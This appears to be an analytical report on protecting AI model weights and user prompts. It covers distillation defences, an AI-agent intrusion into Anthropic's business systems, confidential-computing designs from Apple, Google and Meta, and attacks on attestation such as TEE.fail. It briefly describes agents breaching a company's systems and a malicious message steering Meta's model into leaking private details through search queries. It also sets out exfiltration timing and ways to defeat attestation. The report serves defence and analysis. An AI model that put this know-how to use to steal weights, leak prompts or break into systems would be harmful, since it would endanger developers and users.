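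Five months later Anthropic was more optimistic. It had built test environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and had begun moving some of the necessary controls into its real systems. It planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". The tests did not focus on matching physical security, so they are better evidence of whether people can work this way than of whether isolation would stop a capable attacker. Anthropic hasn't published what they found about productivity.

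### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also imitate a model without access to its weights. In distillation, the competitor collects the model's answers and trains another model on them. The copy is usually worse than the original, but the competitor can get all the answers needed to train it through the developer's own service.

According to rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the new model clearly better at tasks such as coding or hacking. At 10,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts are about 400 MB of text, or 1/2,500 the size of the weights in the example above. They could pass through a 10-megabit connection in just over five minutes, and restricting the connection further would also restrict paying customers.

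Anthropic defends against imitation by making its model's answers less useful for training other models. Users see only a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model shortens and rewords much of what the main model writes between uses of outside tools. When Anthropic trained other models on these altered transcripts, they improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the protection as "not yet highly robust". A drawback is that customers see less of how the model reached its answer. If the defence works, it could also increase the risk of theft, since an attacker who can't imitate a model has more reason to steal its weights.

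An incident in April 2026 shows why a developer would still rather have someone gain unauthorized access to a model than steal its weights. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, which gave them access to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, because the model was still on its own servers.

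### The intrusion of October 2026

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that they got in through third-party software in less than 12 hours. According to Chowdhary (2026) in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, the agents found ways into sales, human resources and IT systems, and Anthropic confirmed limited access.

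The exposed data included meeting notes, pay and job-offer details, and Slack messages. According to AiSeek's news summary *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said that its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company closed off the access the same day. Anthropic also said that nobody had reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

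The intrusion is good evidence that AI agents can quickly get into a well-funded developer's office systems, but weak evidence about how well the weights are protected. The public accounts don't show whether the separation between the two networks held or the agents never tested it. The 12 hours are how long it took to find a way into business systems, not how long it would take to reach a model.

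If an attacker had been copying a 1 TB model and Anthropic had cut the connection after 24 hours, the attacker would have copied about a tenth of it with a limit of 10 megabits per second. At 10 gigabits per second, the attacker would have copied the whole model in under 15 minutes. The stolen office data would also help in a later attempt, because internal messages can reveal who works with the weights, and pay details can suggest who might accept a bribe.

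## Hosting built for private inference: Apple's Private Cloud Compute and similar systems

An inference engine has to work with readable text, so on an ordinary server an administrator or an intruder can read users' prompts too, and careless logging can record them. The end-to-end encryption that WhatsApp and iMessage use would not help, because it keeps the operator out only when the operator's servers don't need to process the text.

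Methods for computing with encrypted data can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review of Google's system by the security company NCC Group. AI inference needs millions to billions of times more computation. Apple, Google and Meta have therefore built systems that decrypt the prompt, but on machines designed to prevent their own operators from looking inside.

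### Trusted execution environments

Most of these systems use a trusted execution environment, in which the processor encrypts a program's share of main memory with a key that the operator's software can't reach. The hypervisor can still start and stop the program, but if it reads the program's memory, it gets only encrypted data. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine this way, which is then called a confidential virtual machine.

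The user also needs to know which program is running inside, since the hardware would equally protect a program that secretly copies every prompt. Attestation proves which program it is. When the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software and signs it with a key unique to that chip. The user's phone sends the prompt only after checking that the chipmaker has certified the key and that the hash belongs to an approved version. Someone still has to inspect the software to know what it does with the data.

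### Apple's five requirements

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. It built servers around its own chips and gave them an operating system cut down from iOS and macOS. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements:

1. The servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards, not even in logs.
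2. Technology enforces the guarantees, so they can't depend on outside components such as a load balancer, which might record requests while someone is debugging it.
3. Staff have no special access that bypasses the guarantees, even during an outage.
4. Nobody can attack one chosen user without trying to break into the whole system.
5. Outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the live servers run the same version.

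A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone prepares the prompt and a single-use token. The token proves that the request comes from a legitimate user but not which one.
2. The phone contacts Apple through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address.
3. A load balancer, which can't read the prompt and doesn't know who sent it, suggests a small group of servers.
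4. The phone checks the certificates and attestations of these servers and compares the hashes of their software with a public log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.
6. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

Apple added two safeguards in case a bug prevents user data from being deleted. The server regularly discards and replaces the memory areas that handle user data. It also gets a new disk encryption key at every restart, which makes anything written to disk before the restart unreadable.

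The servers also do not allow new code to be created while they are running. Ordinary engines compile GPU programs at every start, but a private server needs them compiled in advance so that their hashes can be in the log. Meta's system stores a set of compiled GPU programs and logs it like any other file.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called Apple's design "exceptional". Users still have to trust Apple, which makes the chips and signs the software. Apple would struggle to hide a malicious version, because phones reject any server whose software is not in the log. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a version to publish the software, so a harmful version could in principle run for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it.

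### Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple began running part of Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company's new models use the technology behind Google's Gemini, and that the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using outside tools, run on NVIDIA GPUs at Google Cloud. Apple also still uses its own servers, according to InfoQ (2026).

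Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, describes the new Siri as running on a custom Gemini model. According to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, Apple's executives insist that Siri is not Gemini under another name and does not use the systems that serve Google's customers. Both accounts can be true because a model derived from Gemini can run on separate servers, which matter more for privacy than the model's origin.

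On these servers, Apple no longer designs the chips or guards the building. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, list Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Titan, a Google chip that checks the machine as it starts. Apple added several protections of its own:

- Researchers can inspect the software outside the confidential virtual machine too, including an open-source host system that Apple and Google developed together.
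- A permanent public-key-protected record lists every Google machine that belongs to the system.
- For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on security hardware from at least two independent vendors.
- The keys that prove a server's identity are in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input.

The Google machines did not have all of these protections at the start. Apple wrote that they would gradually reach the full set during a preview over the summer.

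Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, also proposed a scale for private AI services, described in Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). Level 0 is an ordinary cloud service that relies on company policy. Level 1 adds isolated servers that outsiders can audit, and level 2 adds public verification and anonymous requests. Level 3 also defends against side-channel attacks and tampering with hardware before delivery. Because Apple wrote the scale, it is unsurprising that the top level closely matches Apple's own design.

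### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. It was first used for suggestions and recording summaries on Pixel phones, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. The system's ordinary processors use AMD's trusted execution environment (TEE). The models run on Google's TPUs, whose protections are "comparable to a typical TEE", according to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025).

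Anderson and colleagues found that this system ultimately requires trust in Google. The phone encrypts data with a public key, and Google's key service holds the matching private key. The service decrypts the data only for a server that has a permit from Borg Prime, the central program that assigns work in Google's data centres. Borg Prime checks the server's attestation before issuing the permit, so the phone relies on Google's check.

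Google's system protects users well against a single dishonest employee. But the data could still leak if Google "as a whole organization" decided to allow it, for example by making Borg Prime approve altered software. Anderson and colleagues consider some power of this kind unavoidable, because whoever builds the chips could always add a hidden way for data to get out. Apple has the same power over its own chips, but the user's phone checks a public log, which makes software changes easier to notice. At launch, Google published hashes of its programs and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations later.

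Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 working days on the review, which did not cover AMD's technology or the phone apps. Their most notable privacy finding was that, under certain conditions, someone watching the timing of traffic through the relay might be able to identify a user. Google replied that traffic from many other users hides the pattern. That is only partly reassuring, because Sun and Xiao showed that busy traffic hides some timing signals from shared caches but not others.

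### Meta's Private Processing

Meta uses Private Processing to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest replies without being able to read them. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes servers with AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The WhatsApp app checks the servers' attestations itself, using a built-in copy of AMD's root certificate. The hosting company Fastly runs the relay, and Cloudflare, another hosting company, signs a record of every approved program.

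The servers run vLLM and Llama Stack, two of the projects in which Oligo Security found ShadowMQ flaws. Meta removed the parts of vLLM it did not need and accepts weights only in the safetensors format. One virtual machine serves several users at once, so a flaw in the engine could still expose one user's messages to another, despite the encryption that hides messages from the operator.

Two companies examined the system before launch. NCC Group (2025) spent 115 working days on it, according to CyberInsider, and reported 21 issues, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several that would have let an attacker get around attestation:

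- The server read some settings after the processor had computed the hash. As in the NVIDIAScape attack, one of them could make a program load additional code. A dishonest employee could have used it to record messages while the attestation remained valid.
- The hypervisor could give the virtual machine a false list of hardware, including invented devices with permission to read its memory.
- The phone believed the server's own report of which security updates it had installed. Outdated firmware with known flaws could claim to be current.
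- The attestation contained nothing to show when the server had made it. Someone who broke into one server once could have copied its attestation and keys, then used them on a fake server anywhere, indefinitely.

Meta now rejects dangerous settings, checks the hardware list and takes the update status from a certificate that AMD signs. The phone also sends a random number with each connection, which the server must include in its attestation, so an old attestation no longer works. Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It left the other eight unfixed, all of them minor or informational, and explained why.

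All these flaws were in Meta's use of the technology, and Trail of Bits expects other companies to make similar mistakes. Meta has far more resources than most companies, and its system still had eight serious flaws, which is a good reason to distrust any private AI service that outsiders have not reviewed.

One feature of Meta's system sends data out of the protected machine by design. If a question needs current information, the model writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Meta allows up to five queries per prompt, each at most 100 characters, and does not attach the user's identity. Users can see the queries or switch the feature off. But the model determines what each query contains, and a malicious instruction in a message might cause it to include private details. Outside researchers can't examine the model because Meta keeps the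 weights and instructions private.

### Renting confidential GPUs

Other companies can rent similar technology. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview of confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs in June. Google Cloud offers them wherever it offers the standard version.

Such a machine hides data from the cloud company but not necessarily from the customer who rents it, so a chatbot company that rents one could still record all its users' prompts. Google has published open-source software that lets an app encrypt a prompt for a specific attested server, but users still need to know that the server's program keeps no copies.

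Customers may also not want Google to vouch for its own machines. Intel can check attestations for Confidential Space, Google's service for organisations that combine their data. InfoQ reports that the certificate company DigiCert also offers an independent check.

| System | Where the model runs | Who checks the attestation | What outsiders can inspect | Whom users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
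| Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers | Apple's chips | The user's device | Server programs | Apple |
| Private Cloud Compute, Google Cloud | NVIDIA GPUs | The user's device | Server programs and host software, as promised in June 2026 | Apple and the hardware makers |
| Private AI Compute | Google's TPUs | Google's own services | Hashes of programs, at launch | Google |
| Private Processing | NVIDIA GPUs | The user's phone | Programs, but not the model or its instructions | Meta, Cloudflare, AMD and NVIDIA |
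| Rented confidential GPU | NVIDIA GPUs | The customer, the cloud company or an outside verifier | Whatever the customer publishes | The customer and the hardware makers |

### Extending the protection to GPUs

The processor's memory encryption does not cover a GPU, which has its own memory. The confidential virtual machine therefore has to check the GPU before sending it any data. On the H100, according to Meta, this works as follows:

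1. As the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its internal software and records what it loads.
2. The virtual machine asks the GPU for a signed report and compares it with reference values from NVIDIA. If they don't match, the virtual machine shuts down.
3. The GPU closes debugging connections and other interfaces through which the host could observe it.
4. The driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on keys with the GPU and encrypts everything that passes between them.

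The H100 does not encrypt the data in its own memory. That memory is in the same package as the GPU's processor and transfers data extremely fast, which makes it difficult to tap. Meta relies on that difficulty and on the GPU blocking access to its memory during a reset.

When a model spans several GPUs, the traffic between them is another weak point. NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, carries this data unencrypted on the H100 generation. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each token's intermediate result is 8,192 numbers, or about 16 KB. With 160 exchanges per token, each GPU sends about 5 GB of partial results while the model processes a 2,000-token prompt. Someone who could record this traffic might be able to reconstruct the text. Meta points out that no equipment for tapping NVLink is on sale. The newer Blackwell generation can encrypt these links.

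### What private inference costs in speed

Encrypting the link between the processor and the GPU slows only the data that crosses it. Very little data crosses during decoding, mostly the new tokens, but each transfer takes slightly longer. If encryption adds 0.5 milliseconds per step, a small model that needs 5 milliseconds per step becomes 10 percent slower, while a large one that needs 40 milliseconds becomes about 1 percent slower.

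Measurements from 2024 by Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, fit this pattern. The H100's protections slowed most typical language model requests by less than 7 percent, and the slowdown was close to zero for the largest model and for long texts. Links between H100s are unencrypted, so these results don't include any slowdown from encrypting them. Lugani and Narjala promise "minimal performance impact" for Google's Blackwell machines but give no figures.

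Encryption slows work more when it moves a lot of data between the processor and GPU. If encryption cut the link's speed from 50 to 4 GB per second, loading 140 GB of weights would take at least 35 seconds instead of about 3, although reading them from slow storage may take longer than that anyway. Moving the KV cache of a 2,000-token prompt to another machine would take 0.16 seconds instead of 0.01.

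Deleting everything after each request can require far more computation. Meta discards the KV cache when a request ends, which also prevents other users from detecting the cache by timing their own answers. But the phone then has to send the whole conversation again with every new message, and the engine has to read it from the beginning. If each of ten turns adds 500 tokens, the engine reads 27,500 tokens in total. With a cache that lasted for the whole conversation, it would read 5,000.

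### Physical attacks

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's motherboard and one of its DDR5 memory modules and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The parts cost less than $1,000. The attacker also needs administrator rights on the server.

The attack works because Intel's and AMD's processors, to save time, always encrypt the same data at the same address into the same bytes. By watching for repeated patterns, the researchers could work out secret keys used by programs. On Intel's processors, these included the keys that sign attestations, so an unprotected computer could pass for a genuine confidential one. On AMD's, the researchers recovered keys from software inside the virtual machine.

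The protection of an NVIDIA GPU depends on the virtual machine that checks it. With a forged Intel attestation, TEE.fail could make an unprotected system look protected without breaking the GPU's encryption. Battering RAM, a similar attack from the same autumn, used about $50 of parts against servers with older DDR4 memory.

Intel and AMD replied that their technology was never meant to stop attackers with physical access to the memory, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. That limit is reasonable for a company protecting its data from other customers of the same cloud, but less satisfactory for services that promise to keep out their own operator, whose technicians can open the servers.

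The companies' additional measures limit the damage. After Trail of Bits raised the problem, Meta began publishing a list of the processors in its system, so a key stolen from some other machine is not enough. Its servers also create new keys for every connection. On Google's machines, Apple requires proof from a second vendor's hardware for critical components, so a forged Intel signature alone should fail. Before sealing its own servers, Apple photographs their parts in high resolution, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the servers arrive. TEE.fail did not test Apple's servers.

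These protections don't stop an attack on a machine on the approved list. The best protection in that case is that the attacker can't choose whose data the machine receives. If one of 10,000 servers is compromised and requests are spread evenly, each request has a 0.01 percent chance of reaching it. Someone who sends 1,000 requests then has about a 10 percent chance of exposing at least one. This makes the attack of little use against a particular politician or journalist, but an attacker who wants anyone's data would still collect 0.01 percent of all requests.

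### Debugging without access

Engineers usually investigate a fault by logging in to the server, reading its logs and looking at what was in memory when a program crashed. Private systems restrict all three because each could reveal a user's prompt. Apple left remote login and general-purpose logging out of its servers, and only measurements that Apple has defined in advance can leave them.

Meta lets text leave the server only if it matches an approved pattern. The list of patterns is part of the attested software, so an engineer who needs one more line of information has to change the code, have it reviewed and release a new version. Meta normally releases its basic system image once a week. Staff can also use a separate diagnostic tool to run a few fixed queries on a running server, with limits on how often they can use it.

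Google switched off crash dumps, which are copies of a program's memory, but NCC Group noticed that staff could still read a crashed program's error messages. Google said its software removes everything from these messages except fixed text written by its programmers, but Anderson and colleagues had to rely on Google's word for this.

These restrictions would make faults like Anthropic's in 2025 even harder to diagnose. Anthropic's engineers could at least read conversations that users had submitted as feedback. In a private system, staff can't look up a bad answer on the server even with the user's permission, so the user has to send it to them. WhatsApp can create a report with the request, the answer and the server's attestation, but only for users who turned this feature on beforehand.

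During an outage, staff can't use the kind of emergency login that OpenAI added after December 2024. Google has a repair mode with wider permissions, but it works only before the service starts, and entering it requires a fresh installation. Since the servers keep no user data, staff can reinstall a server without losing anything, but a fault that appears only with certain private prompts may come back.

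### Detecting abuse without identities

Providers of ordinary chatbots look for users who repeatedly try to get dangerous instructions or who collect answers to train a competing model. A private system can't link a user's requests to one another, so it has to check each one separately.

Google checks every answer with filters that run inside trusted execution environments. Meta also runs classifiers in such environments, and disguises the amount of data sent to them to keep its staff from inferring a classifier's result from the traffic. These filters can block an answer, but when one makes a mistake, nobody at either company can read the message to find out why.

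Anonymous tokens let a provider limit how much each person uses the service. When a phone requests a token, the provider can check that the phone belongs to a real user who has not requested too many. It then signs the token without seeing its number, so it can't recognise the token when the phone uses it later. This stops one account from sending millions of requests. But if someone uses many accounts, the provider can't use the content of the requests to link them.

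The danger of misuse depends on what the service can do. Someone who misuses a tool for summarising WhatsApp messages gains little, but a general assistant that can write programs and use other tools is more attractive to misusers. Apple now runs tasks of that kind on Private Cloud Compute. A provider could let its servers report suspicious requests, but any report detailed enough to identify the user would break the promise that nobody can identify who sent a request.
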